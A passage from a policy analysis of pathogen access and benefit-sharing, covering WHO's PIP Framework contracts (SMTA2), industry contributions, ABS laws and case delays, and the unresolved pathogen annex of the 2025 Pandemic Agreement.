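- reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine;
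- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties;
- grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers, or to WHO, which can pass them on.

Real-time production means vaccine as it comes off the production line, rather than surplus that a company or government donates later. A footnote lets WHO negotiate the two vaccine percentages within a range of 5–20%. The model contract sets no minimum for antivirals and leaves the number of treatment courses as an "X" for WHO and the company to fill in.

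Rizk and colleagues cite a review of 14 SMTA2s with manufacturers of influenza products, in which every company chose to donate and reserve products instead of granting licences. A company could have chosen the two licensing options and promised no doses. One likely reason none did is that promising a share of pandemic output costs a company nothing until a pandemic begins, whereas a licence can help a competitor straight away. This significantly limits what the contracts offer a country that wants to make its own vaccine.

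Makers of diagnostic tests and other pandemic products need to choose only one option. They can donate test kits or reserve them at affordable prices, support laboratories in developing countries, help transfer technology, or grant either kind of licence. Strobeyko found one contract to reserve 250,000 diagnostic kits and another to donate 25 million syringes.

Universities and research institutes must sign too, but they need only "consider" contributing. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, 29 of 76 such institutions offered a contribution, usually training. The University of Siena, for example, hosted a workshop on laboratory quality and safety for national influenza centres, including Indonesia's.

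Other benefits in the Framework depend on goodwill. The planned WHO stockpile would start with 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million to help contain the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic began. But the Framework states only that governments "should urge" manufacturers to donate these doses, to charge poorer countries less, and to set aside part of each production cycle for them.

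### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer makes 20 million doses of pandemic vaccine a week and has agreed to donate 10% to WHO and reserve another 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Each week WHO receives 2 million free doses and can buy 2 million more, leaving 16 million for other customers. After twelve weeks, the manufacturer has made 240 million doses, donated 24 million and reserved 24 million for WHO to buy.

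A share of real-time production also gets doses to WHO sooner, with the first arriving in the first week. If the company filled its other orders first, WHO would receive nothing for almost ten weeks while the company made those 192 million doses.

Setting WHO's share as a percentage also spreads shortages across all recipients. If output halved to 10 million doses a week, WHO's donated and reserved shares would each halve to 1 million, and other customers would get 8 million instead of 16 million. In 2009, by contrast, production delays first affected the countries waiting for donated vaccine.

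Actual contracts are often less generous than this example. Strobeyko found that many vaccine makers had agreed to donate 8% and reserve 2%. The table applies those percentages, and the lowest ones in the model contract, to the same imaginary manufacturer.

| Commitment | Donated each week | Reserved each week | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% donated, 10% reserved | 2 million | 2 million | 16 million |
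| 8% donated, 2% reserved | 1.6 million | 0.4 million | 18 million |
| 5% donated, 5% reserved | 1 million | 1 million | 18 million |

Strobeyko considers the 8% and 2% package arguably consistent with the Framework's flexibility. That reading is generous, because the footnote with the 5–20% range is attached to each percentage separately, and 2% is below the range. The package fits only if the range applies to the combined share. WHO may still prefer 8% and 2% to 5% and 5%, because more of the doses are free.

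### The annual contribution

SMTA2 secures products for a future pandemic, but laboratories need money before one begins. The Framework therefore introduced a partnership contribution, an annual payment to WHO from companies that use GISRS and make influenza vaccines, diagnostics or medicines. Together they pay half of the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, making their share about $28 million.

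The running costs used in this calculation exclude the contributions themselves, because otherwise spending the companies' money on the network could raise their bill the next year. The companies' total can still change if the cost of running the network changes. Suerie Moon, writing in the same briefing as Strobeyko, reports that the total rose to $33.7 million starting in 2025. If companies still pay half, this implies running costs of about $67 million.

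The Framework required payments to be divided among companies based on "transparency and equity" and on the companies' nature and capacities. It left the details, including how much each company should pay, to the director-general, the advisory group and industry. Payments were due to start in 2012. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012), the advisory group was still discussing a formula with industry that October, while WHO, which was short of money, wanted companies to pay by the end of the year.

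WHO now divides the bill according to companies' sales of seasonal influenza products. It sends companies and institutions a questionnaire every year to find out who should pay, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. If the division were strictly proportional, a company with a quarter of the sales would pay $7 million of a $28 million total.

Seasonal sales are a reasonable basis for an annual payment, even though the Framework excludes seasonal viruses, because companies sell seasonal vaccine every year and rely on GISRS to find the strains for it. Pandemic vaccine sales would be a poor basis, since companies may sell almost none for years. Moon argues that the formula is difficult to copy for other diseases because many potentially pandemic pathogens have no comparable market between outbreaks.

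The Framework sets no percentages for dividing the money between preparedness and response. The director-general proposes a split to WHO's Executive Board, on the advisory group's advice. Preparedness money can go to laboratories, surveillance and studies of how much illness influenza causes. Part of the money goes into a reserve for the next influenza pandemic, and part pays for the WHO staff who run the Framework.

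The reserve could not buy much vaccine. At a hypothetical price of $5 a dose, even a full year's $28 million would buy 5.6 million doses, less than three weeks of the vaccine reserved for WHO in the worked example. A reservation gives WHO a place in the queue, but WHO still has to find the money to buy the doses.

### Tracking viruses and advising WHO

Indonesia had objected that it could not tell where its viruses went. The Framework addresses this with the Influenza Virus Traceability Mechanism, a public online system that records the movement of materials into, within and out of GISRS. The laboratories that receive a virus must also send a summary of their analyses to the country it came from.

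During a pandemic emergency, the director-general may relax the requirement to record every shipment of the pandemic strain. This prevents paperwork from delaying urgent work, but it makes the records less complete when the viruses are most valuable. The system tracks physical material, so it cannot show who has downloaded a sequence.

An advisory group of 18 experts monitors the arrangement, with members from three countries in each of WHO's six regions. It reports every year on virus sharing, benefits, laboratories and the use of money. It can recommend action to the director-general but cannot itself remove a laboratory from the network. Manufacturers have no seats, although the group may consult them. Governments asked for an "oversight mechanism" in their 2007 resolution but changed the term to "advisory mechanism" that November.

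### If a company refuses to sign or deliver

WHO cannot force a company to sign an SMTA2, but it can deny GISRS viruses to companies that refuse. Recipients that have signed may normally pass material only to others with a contract. In exceptional cases, the director-general can allow a transfer while asking the new recipient to sign.

This penalty deters a company only to the extent that it needs samples from GISRS. A company that can work from a published sequence may not need one. A government may also give its viruses directly to a company, provided it sends the same material to GISRS as a priority. Such a deal would fall outside SMTA2.

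The original contract covered only recipients of the material, so a manufacturer could also avoid it by hiring another laboratory to work with the virus. In 2019 the World Health Assembly amended the terms to require such a manufacturer to sign its own SMTA2, as Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* reported. The United States supported the change but maintained that the Framework does not and should not cover "genetic material". The US probably meant sequence information, because the Framework clearly covers extracted RNA.

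If a company signs and then fails to deliver, the model contract requires the parties to try negotiation first and then go to binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute. The model sets no fine for late or missing doses. It leaves the conditions of arbitration to the parties, and the signed contracts differ. The Japanese company Denka Seiken accepted arbitration in Geneva under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Other contracts start with non-binding conciliation, and some of these provide for no further step.

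The company may also be able to invoke a force majeure clause, which releases a party from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them. The model contract leaves this clause blank. According to Strobeyko's summary, Rourke analysed the signed contracts and found that these clauses were broad and often confidential, and that some counted pandemic influenza as force majeure. A company with such a clause could argue that the pandemic had released it from its promise to supply pandemic vaccine. This is the most serious weakness in the contracts, and because many of the clauses are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies could make this argument.

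Governments can interfere with deliveries too. The contract binds WHO and the manufacturer but not the country where the factory is, so it would not stop that country's government from putting its own population first, as Australia did in 2009.

*Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* describes WHO as a mediator between the countries that provide viruses and the companies that use them. Negotiators expected this role to give developing countries a fairer result, but according to the article, WHO probably doesn't have enough bargaining power. Strobeyko thinks it is unrealistic to expect WHO to routinely take wealthy companies to court or arbitration.

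### Negotiating a "standard" contract

The model SMTA2 leaves liability, warranties, duration, termination, force majeure and governing law for the parties to agree, so WHO has to negotiate both legal terms and benefits with each recipient. It must also review its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years, and may have to renegotiate them if circumstances have changed.

Strobeyko reports that these negotiations could delay urgent work, though he does not give their typical length. Laboratories could not release a virus until the recipient had a contract, which risked slowing virus sharing and harming public health. WHO and its partners responded with a shipment notice that lets a laboratory send the virus while negotiations continue and notifies the recipient that it must accept an SMTA2 or cancel its request.

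The notice reduces the delay but somewhat weakens WHO's bargaining position. Once a company has the virus, WHO can no longer withhold that sample to obtain better terms. It can refuse later shipments, but this matters less to a company that already has the strain it needs.

The completed contracts vary in other ways. Some make the recipient liable for certain costs but exclude those caused by gross negligence or deliberate misconduct by WHO's employees. Under GSK's contract, some transfers to its contractors do not count as passing the virus on if the contractors return or destroy it. Many details are in confidential "term sheets" attached to the contracts.

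Strobeyko concludes that future pathogen contracts should leave less of the legal wording to individual negotiation. He would standardise dispute settlement, liability and force majeure, limit confidentiality, and rule out a pandemic emergency as an excuse for failing to deliver. He would still let recipients choose among different benefits. This distinction is sensible because syringe makers and vaccine makers have different things to offer but don't need different definitions of force majeure.

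He would also have diplomats agree on the main principles first and leave the detailed drafting to lawyers. Gian Luca Burci, another contributor to the briefing, warns that hundreds of separate contracts could overwhelm WHO. He suggests replacing them with standard conditions that would apply automatically to anyone who receives a sample. That would remove the delay, but governments would have to settle in advance what each kind of recipient owes.

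## What has conditional access delivered and cost since 2011?

No influenza pandemic has begun since governments adopted the PIP Framework in 2011, so no company has yet had to supply the pandemic vaccine it promised. But companies that use WHO's laboratory network have been paying annual contributions for more than a decade, and countries have used the money to train staff and strengthen laboratories.

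### Vaccine on paper

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, marking the Framework's 2026 anniversary, gives the latest totals. WHO has signed more than 100 SMTA2s, the contracts with recipients outside its network. Manufacturers have promised WHO about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

The number of contracts is a poor guide to their value, because most are with universities and research institutes, which are only required to consider contributing. In its progress report to June 2023, WHO counted 32 makers of influenza vaccines and antivirals, of which only 14 (44%) had a contract. The share was the same in 2021 and 2022, and WHO was aiming for 50% in 2023.

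The companies that have signed appear to include the largest producers. WHO estimated in the same report that it had secured about 10% of pandemic production, or more than 420 million doses. That implies total production of about 4.2 billion doses, close to the low end of Rockman and Laurie's projection for a pandemic's first year. Many signatories have promised about a tenth of their own output, so their pledges can add up to a tenth of world output only if the signatories produce nearly all of it.

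If one dose per person were enough, 420 million doses would protect about 5% of the world's population. If few people had been exposed to the virus before, each person might need two doses, which would halve that share.

Companies must supply all these products only in an influenza pandemic, so COVID-19 did not test the contracts. Nobody yet knows whether companies would deliver on time, whether they would claim that the pandemic itself excused them, or whether governments would let the doses leave the country.

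Some governments are seeking their own supply. In May 2026 PAHO (2026) announced an agreement with CSL Seqirus that reserves a fixed percentage of the company's worldwide pandemic influenza vaccine for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean that choose to take part. The agreement may help those countries, but the same factories also have to fill rich countries' advance orders, so each new reservation leaves less vaccine for countries that have neither a reservation nor an advance order.

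### What the contributions paid for

By 2026 companies had paid WHO $350 million. They paid between 97% and 99% of each year's bill from 2013 to 2021, though often late. Only 52% of the money for 2022 arrived in the year WHO sent the invoice. The overall payment record is good for a scheme that rests on an assembly resolution rather than a treaty.

WHO reserves part of companies' contributions for the next pandemic. By June 2023, companies had paid in $282.9 million, and the reserve stood at $76.7 million with interest. WHO had budgeted another $30 million for preparedness in 2022 and 2023, and after eighteen months it had spent or committed $18.3 million of that. Two-thirds of the $18.3 million, or $12.2 million, went to laboratories and surveillance.

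Much of the work was training. In those eighteen months, WHO reported that 61 countries received a total of 151 courses on detecting and responding to outbreaks, and that 83 countries received laboratory training. Staff in 11 countries learned to ship infectious material, which requires a certificate. WHO also recognised new national influenza centres in Bhutan and the Maldives, which brought the total to 151 centres in 127 countries, up from 121 in 2009.

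Results elsewhere were mixed. All 48 countries that received help with regulating medicines had put a regulatory approach in place by 2022, up from 41 a year earlier. But the number of countries that had written or updated an influenza pandemic plan stayed at 37 out of 65.

It is hard to know how much of this progress would have happened anyway. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) calls the Framework the only functioning global ABS system for public health, but says its funds are limited and supplement other money. Even if WHO had kept no reserve and spent nothing on its own staff, $350 million would come to about $290,000 a year for each of the 86 countries it has supported, enough for training and equipment but not for a national surveillance system.

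Some recipients still value it highly. Ali Elghamrawy, chairman of the Egyptian Drug Authority, credits WHO's support under the Framework with helping Egypt become the first African country to reach the third level of WHO's regulatory scale for both vaccines and medicines. WHO chose to publish his comment, so it is not independent evidence, but the result he cites is concrete, and Egypt obtained it before any pandemic.

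### Did countries share more viruses?

The Framework was supposed to encourage countries to send in dangerous influenza viruses. WHO's progress report measures this by the percentage of countries with human cases of animal influenza that shared viruses with the network. That percentage fell from 80% in 2021 to 57% in 2022.

The fall was probably less serious than it looks. The 2022 figure of 57% covers seven countries, four of which shared. The 2021 figure must have covered a different number, because 80% of seven is not a whole number. If it covered five, four countries shared in each year, and the percentage fell only because more countries had cases. With so few countries, one government's decision can change the figure by 14 percentage points or more.

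Shipments of influenza samples in general were rising. A WHO fund pays to send viruses and specimens to WHO's collaborating centres. In the first half of 2022, 69 countries used it for 92 shipments, and in the first half of 2023, 86 countries used it for 123. WHO attributes the increase to recovery from the COVID-19 years and to more influenza in circulation. Many such shipments contain seasonal viruses, which the Framework does not cover, so the increase is not evidence that the promise of vaccine persuaded countries to share.

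Indonesia's complaint led to a system that pays for laboratories in poorer countries. It is unproven whether the system has also led countries to share more viruses or share them sooner. A fair test would compare how quickly countries sent potentially pandemic viruses before and after 2011, but these figures do not allow that comparison.

### A company that never needs a sample

WHO can require an SMTA2 only from a company that requests a virus from WHO's network. A company that makes a vaccine from the virus's published genetic sequence therefore has no reason to sign one.

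COVID-19 showed how quickly a company could work from a published genome. On 11 January 2020 the virologist Edward Holmes posted the new coronavirus's genome on an open website on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen, whose Shanghai laboratory had sequenced it. Within two days the US company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for their vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for one of the virus's proteins. Its designers could write those instructions using the published genome. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

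No agreement like the PIP Framework covered coronaviruses at the time. Such an agreement would have applied to Moderna's design work only if it covered sequence information, because the company did not need a virus sample for that work. Researchers later needed live virus to test whether antibodies from vaccinated people could stop it. By then they could isolate it from patients in many countries, and no single government controlled the supply.

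Influenza companies are not yet in the same position, since most still need a physical virus to grow in eggs. They also need seasonal strains every year, which gives them a commercial reason to stay on good terms with WHO's network. This may be why the largest producers have signed.

Their dependence could weaken. WHO warns that its estimate of 420 million doses assumes existing technologies and may change as companies adopt newer ones. If companies that worked from sequences and had no contract made half of all pandemic influenza vaccine, the share promised to WHO would fall from 11% to about 5.5%, even if every company that had signed honored its contract.

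Governments could close the loophole by attaching conditions to the data as well, as they have tried to do for genetic resources in general. Under a 2024 decision of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, large companies that benefit from sequence information should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into a common pool, the Cali Fund. A company with $10 billion in revenue would contribute $10 million at the revenue rate. These rates are indicative, and *Navigating the policy landscape*, the 2026 review of national ABS laws, notes that the fund was not designed for pathogens.

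A payment like this avoids the delays that conditions on data can cause. Public laboratories as well as Moderna used the coronavirus genome, and they designed diagnostic tests within days because anyone could download it without asking. If every user had to register or sign a contract first, companies would find it harder to escape their obligations, but health laboratories would have another step to complete at the start of an outbreak. Negotiators of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement are still arguing about how to balance these effects.

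The release also shows that data can be delayed for reasons unrelated to benefits. Zhang's laboratory had the genome by 5 January, about six days before Holmes published it. Chinese authorities had restricted what laboratories could publish about the outbreak. China was not asking for vaccine or money in return for the data, so the delay should be classed as political control of information, not as a result of ABS.

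### How long do conditions hold up a response?

An ABS law can delay a sample in a fairly predictable way. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* (Horsington, Abbeloos and colleagues, 2023) describes how a foreign researcher first asks the country's official contact point for the rules, then negotiates consent and terms with the responsible authority. That may be the ministry of health, the environment or the interior, and sometimes several ministries claim authority over the same virus. A researcher who breaks the rules can face a fine or a criminal sentence, and so has reason to wait until the requirements are clear.

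A sample delayed by benefit-sharing rules looks the same to the receiving laboratory as one delayed for another reason. Many governments license exports of dangerous microbes to prevent their use as weapons, and would do so even if nobody had asked for benefits. A ministry may refuse to share because of a quarrel with another government. A laboratory may have no certified shipper, or may be unable to grow the virus. Critics of ABS sometimes attribute the whole delay to benefit-sharing rules, so each case needs its own explanation.

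Brazil's Zika outbreak is the clearest case against ABS law. Horsington and colleagues write that foreign researchers struggled to get samples and data in 2016, and they blame this largely on Brazilian rules about transferring genetic material. They do not say how long the delay lasted. It ended when the virus spread to Puerto Rico, where CDC researchers could collect samples without Brazil's permission. Puerto Rico had reported its first locally acquired infection in December 2015, so American scientists had another source fairly early in the epidemic.

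The episode weakens both the case for withholding samples and the case for Brazil's rules. Control over a virus gives a country the most bargaining power while the virus is found nowhere else. If the disease spreads during the negotiation, the country loses that power, and the world has lost the time spent negotiating.

Accounts conflict about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe disease caused by another coronavirus. In June 2012 doctors in Saudi Arabia took a specimen from a patient, and the specimen went to Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands. The discovery of a new virus became public on 20 September. Saudi Arabia later learned that Erasmus had applied for a patent covering parts of the virus's genome and was sending the virus to other researchers under its own contract. The government objected that this violated its sovereign rights.

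Horsington and colleagues say that the dispute prevented sample sharing and held back research on drugs and vaccines. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke say that Erasmus kept distributing the virus despite the Saudi claim. Both could be right if Erasmus kept sharing the first virus while newer samples stayed in Saudi Arabia, but neither account reports how many requests failed or how much time researchers lost. The three months between the specimen and the announcement are the only interval with clear dates, and the Saudi objection cannot explain them because it came afterwards.

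The PIP Framework did not cover MERS. Chan, still WHO's director-general, urged countries to send MERS viruses to WHO's collaborating centres and not to make private arrangements, but WHO had no agreed contract to offer for a coronavirus. It has since set up a voluntary alternative, the BioHub, whose first laboratory opened in Switzerland in 2021 and tested its procedures on variants of the COVID-19 virus.

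The H7N9 bird flu virus did fall under the Framework. China promptly published the virus's first sequences in 2013, but The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld H7N9 samples from American laboratories for more than a year, despite repeated requests. That is the longest delay among these cases.

However, the delay is weak evidence against ABS. The newspaper described the delay as coming amid a growing trade dispute between China and the United States, and mentioned no demand for vaccine or payment. The Framework had already set the terms on which countries would share such a virus, but WHO could not force a government to comply.

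The PIP Framework does not cover seasonal influenza viruses, so a country's general ABS law may apply to them. If a permit takes two months, a virus sample could arrive too late for the WHO meeting on vaccine strains for which it was collected. In 2019 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to study access to pathogens, with particular attention to influenza.

*Navigating the policy landscape* says that national approval procedures and extra bilateral requirements may delay the sharing of influenza viruses, but this describes a risk, not a measured delay. Delays with other causes are easier to document. In 2017, a usable vaccine strain took seven weeks to obtain because the first candidate grew poorly, and no ABS law was involved.

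Foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, circulates in Africa, Asia and parts of South America, and vaccine makers need recent viruses to keep up with it. Horsington and colleagues report that delays in getting viruses from the field disrupt the production of new vaccines. They add that national access rules often exempt testing whether an existing vaccine works against a new strain, but cover using that strain to make a better vaccine. A laboratory might therefore find that a vaccine no longer works and then have to negotiate before anyone could replace it.

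Several of the paper's authors work for companies that make animal vaccines, so they have an interest in the matter. But others run laboratories in Kenya, Ethiopia, Botswana and Thailand, so the complaint doesn't come only from rich countries. The paper describes how ABS laws ordinarily work, without a trade dispute or patent quarrel in the background, which makes it more useful on this point than the better-known cases involving human pathogens.

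ABS rules have obstructed access to some viruses, and Zika and foot-and-mouth disease are the best examples. Showing that the rules have seriously slowed the response to a human epidemic would require dates for each request, permit and shipment, which the published accounts of these outbreaks rarely provide.

### How many countries have such laws?

Access rules could cause delays in many countries. *Navigating the policy landscape* examined all 193 members of the United Nations and found that 93 have binding ABS rules that cover pathogens. Another nine have rules that exclude pathogens, three are unclear, and the paper found no relevant law in the other 88. Most of the 93 require a foreign user to get permission or meet some other condition before receiving a sample.

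| Region | Countries | Laws cover pathogens | Condition before access | Prior consent required | Benefit-sharing required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 17 |
| Americas | 35 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Asia | 47 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Europe | 43 | 29 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Oceania | 14 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 193 | 93 | 75 | 61 | 55 |

Europe has the most laws that cover pathogens, but more than half of them let users have samples without prior permission. In Africa, every such law sets a condition. The difference matches each side's interests, since many of the companies and institutes that use samples are in Europe, and African governments want a return for supplying samples.

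The laws differ most on sequence information. Of the 93, 21 expressly include it, 29 exclude it, five may include it, and 38 do not mention it. None of the 29 European laws includes it and 24 exclude it, while ten of the 22 African laws include it and none excludes it. A researcher who combines sequences from several countries could therefore owe something to one government, nothing to another and an unknown amount to a third.

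At least 82 of the 93 laws provide for both fines and criminal liability. The review counted legal provisions but did not measure how often officials enforce them or how long it takes to get a permit. A strict law administered efficiently could cause less delay than a vague one that nobody knows how to apply.

### When reporting brings punishment

A government may also hesitate to share because of how other countries will react. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron two days later. South African scientists had found it quickly because they had a strong sequencing network, and they made their data available to researchers abroad.

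Other governments responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries on 26 November, and the United States restricted travel from eight countries in the region three days later. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were like punishing the country for detecting the variant. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had already reached Europe when South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

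The bans changed what a government could expect from openness, although they did not result from any ABS rule and South Africa had asked for nothing in return for its data. A country that reports early may lose tourists and trade within days, while any vaccine that comes from its data will take months and may go to other countries first. Reporting late, or lacking the laboratories to notice, avoids the immediate loss.

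South Africa continued to share information, and its scientists reported two more Omicron subvariants the following spring. The harm to future reporting is therefore a risk rather than an observed result. That risk may be greater for governments with weaker scientific institutions or more dependence on tourism.

A share of future vaccine would do little to remove that risk. A government that fears border closures needs money soon after it reports an outbreak, or a credible promise that other countries will not close their borders without good reason. The PIP Framework offers neither, because its drafters were addressing a different grievance.

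### Can a trade in samples be fair?

Some legal scholars think better contracts would not solve the problem, because the mistake was to make vaccines part of a trade. In *'Equity' in the Pandemic Treaty*, Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues write that equity requires treating people in unequal positions differently, according to their circumstances. In a trade, what each side gets depends instead on what it has to offer.

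When countries trade virus samples directly for vaccine, a poor country with an outbreak of a new virus can bargain for doses. Another poor country without an outbreak has no samples to trade, though it needs the vaccine just as much because its people are in equal danger if the virus spreads. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke argue that access to medicine is a human right and should not depend on how many samples a government has traded.

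They also expect the trade to work badly in practice. Providers gain by holding out for better offers, and users gain by getting around the contract, for instance through sequence information, and both habits destroy trust. Provider countries may also come to rely on promised vaccine that never arrives, and prepare less than they otherwise would. Under the PIP Framework, the two sides bargain on unequal terms, because countries accept a fixed contract in advance while companies negotiate theirs with WHO.

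The Framework partly answers the first objection, that a trade ignores need, because WHO is to distribute the vaccine by risk and need, regardless of who supplied the virus. Bargaining determines only the total amount of vaccine. The objection is therefore much stronger against deals between one country and one company than against a common pool.

The objections about incentives are harder to answer. The sequence loophole exists, more than half of influenza manufacturers had no contract in 2022, and several of the signed contracts may excuse companies from their obligations in a pandemic, the event WHO wrote them for. A health ministry that counted on its share of the 11% would be taking a considerable risk.

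Defenders of ABS reply that countries with nothing to bargain with have done worse. In 2009 governments shared H1N1 viruses freely, and rich countries bought almost all the vaccine. In 2020 scientists in China published the coronavirus genome without conditions. Hampton and colleagues themselves report that high-income countries then secured significantly more doses than they needed, and many low-income countries could not vaccinate their populations. Even the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, accepts part of this account. Its *Statement 1 December 2025* (2025) lists rapid access to pathogens and sequences among what worked during COVID-19, and the equitable supply of vaccines and other products as what did not.

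This reply is strong against anyone who expects generosity to be enough. Hampton and colleagues would replace the trade with open sharing and a separate supply of medicines based on solidarity. But the governments that would have to pay for that supply bought more than they needed in 2021, and they would have to agree to pay without getting secure access to samples in return.

The power to withhold virus samples might not have helped poorer countries in 2020, because the coronavirus reached so many countries so quickly that no government could have withheld it for long, and vaccine makers already had the sequence. Poorer countries would have needed contracts signed before the pandemic, when companies did not yet know which virus they would want or where it would appear. The PIP Framework arranged such contracts for influenza, which is the best argument in its favour.

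The choice between the two approaches also depends on what would replace the existing promises. Sharing samples freely would remove the delays that ABS laws cause, which would benefit everyone. But unless governments first create a separate vaccine supply with its own funding, poorer countries that gave up the PIP contracts would lose their claim to about 11% of pandemic production and get nothing definite in return.

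## Why is the pathogen annex to the 2025 Pandemic Agreement still not agreed?

On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. They postponed its most disputed part, an annex with the rules for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. The governments say they want both rapid sharing of pathogens and fair sharing of vaccines. They disagree about which of these should be a legal duty, who should owe it, and when it should begin.

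### Vaccine supply in 2021

Developing countries' distrust of voluntary promises comes largely from the COVID-19 pandemic. COVAX, an international scheme to buy and distribute vaccines, planned to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in mid-January 2022. By then, according to WHO, 36 of its 194 member states had vaccinated less than 10% of their people and 88 had vaccinated less than 40%, while many richer countries were giving third doses. *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, describes how people in poorer countries waited months for vaccines while wealthier nations stockpiled them.

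COVAX was hurt by export limits as well as late donations. It had a purchase contract with its largest early supplier, a company in India, but from the spring of 2021 the Indian government held back vaccine exports to supply its own population. A stricter contract with the company would not have overridden the government. The experience gives developing countries good reason to distrust promises, but it also suggests that the binding contracts with manufacturers they now want would solve only part of the problem.

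### What each side wanted from the treaty

Richer governments, notably the European Union (EU), wanted duties on prevention and surveillance because an outbreak caught early may never reach them. Much of the work would fall on poorer countries, which wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines, tests and medicines. Think Global Health's *Negotiators finalize terms pandemic agreement* describes a 20% share of production as a central demand of African countries. *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) recounts the tense final debates and the trade-offs that produced a text in April 2025.

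The prevention duties are binding but loosely worded. Under Article 4 of the treaty (WHO, 2025), each party "shall" strengthen surveillance and develop plans on matters such as new diseases, the spread of infections from animals to people, and laboratory safety, "subject to the availability of resources" and in light of its national circumstances. A government that did little could plausibly say it lacked the money. Any guidelines the parties later write on these duties will not bind them.

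Most of the treaty's promises to poorer countries are also weak. These countries wanted companies to transfer the technology for making vaccines, but the treaty says this will happen "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, some high-income countries were highly protective of their industries' technology. Third World Network concluded that, apart from the pending annex, the treaty relies heavily on voluntary commitments. Article 12, which creates the PABS system, was therefore poorer countries' best chance to get something they could enforce.

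### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 puts access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing", a phrase that also appears in the 2011 influenza framework. Both sides accept the phrase but read it differently. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, takes it to mean that access and benefit-sharing should have similar legal force. The EU keeps the phrase in its own proposals while leaving manufacturers free not to take part. In one passage, the EU uses it to mean that the annex and the first contracts with companies should take effect at the same time.

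In a pandemic emergency, WHO's highest level of alarm, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, as quoted in Connected to India's *WHO member states adopt historic Pandemic Agreement to strengthen global health security*. The Lowy Institute explains that, under legally binding contracts, the company donates at least 10% of its production and offers the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO distributes the products according to public health risk and need.

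The word "targeting" makes the 20% a goal, although some news reports described it as a minimum. Only the 10% donation is a firm minimum. A company that donated 10% but could not reserve the full remainder might still comply, depending on how much flexibility its contract allows.

Article 12 does not define "participating manufacturer". The annex has to define that term, along with "pathogen with pandemic potential" and the materials and data that the system covers. The definition of "participating manufacturer" may affect vaccine supply more than the percentages do.

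Suppose companies worldwide make one billion vaccine doses during a pandemic emergency, and every participating manufacturer donates 10% and reserves another 10%. The table shows what WHO could distribute if participants made 100%, 60%, or 30% of the doses.

| Share made by participants | Donated to WHO | Reserved for WHO to buy | Left for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 million | 100 million | 800 million |
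| 60% | 60 million | 60 million | 880 million |
| 30% | 30 million | 30 million | 940 million |

With 30% participation, WHO would have 60 million doses, or 6% of the total. Raising participation to 60% would add 60 million. Raising the target from 20% to 25% instead would add only 15 million. WHO would also have to pay for the reserved doses. At a hypothetical $5 each, the 100 million in the top row would cost $500 million.

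### Why the whole treaty is waiting

Under the assembly's resolution, the treaty will open for signature only after the assembly has adopted the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* (2025). Greenup and Morich warn that this could take years.

The arrangement protects poorer countries from accepting prevention duties before they know what they will receive. It also means richer countries get no treaty duties on prevention until they agree on benefits. Both sides have a reason to finish, but each can hope the other will give way first.

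If a pandemic emergency begins before the treaty is in force, the resolution only "urges" governments to act in line with it voluntarily. Poorer countries would again depend on the kind of promise they distrust.

### Who has to sign a contract?

Governments have not agreed on whether a manufacturer must join the system to use the pathogens. They have accepted that manufacturers in the system will have binding contracts with WHO. The draft annex of 24 October 2025 came from the Bureau, the six officials who steer the talks. That draft, WHO's *IGWG3 Draft PABS Annex Text Advance Version* (2025), would have required a contract from any manufacturer that sought pathogen materials or sequence information through the system.

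The EU (2025) deleted that requirement in its drafting suggestions of 7 November 2025. Under its version, governments would "encourage" manufacturers to sign contracts "willingly". Universities and other non-profit bodies would not have to sign, but the EU would encourage them to contribute through training and scientific collaboration.

To give companies a reason to join, the EU proposed exempting them from national access and benefit-sharing laws for products under a WHO contract, and no country could demand further benefits for those products. Since 93 countries have access laws that cover pathogens, one contract in place of many separate negotiations could be valuable. The system would start only when enough manufacturers had signed.

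But the exemption is most useful to companies that need physical samples. Only 21 of those 93 laws expressly cover sequence information, so a company that designs vaccines from published sequences may have few obligations to be exempted from, and therefore little reason to sign.

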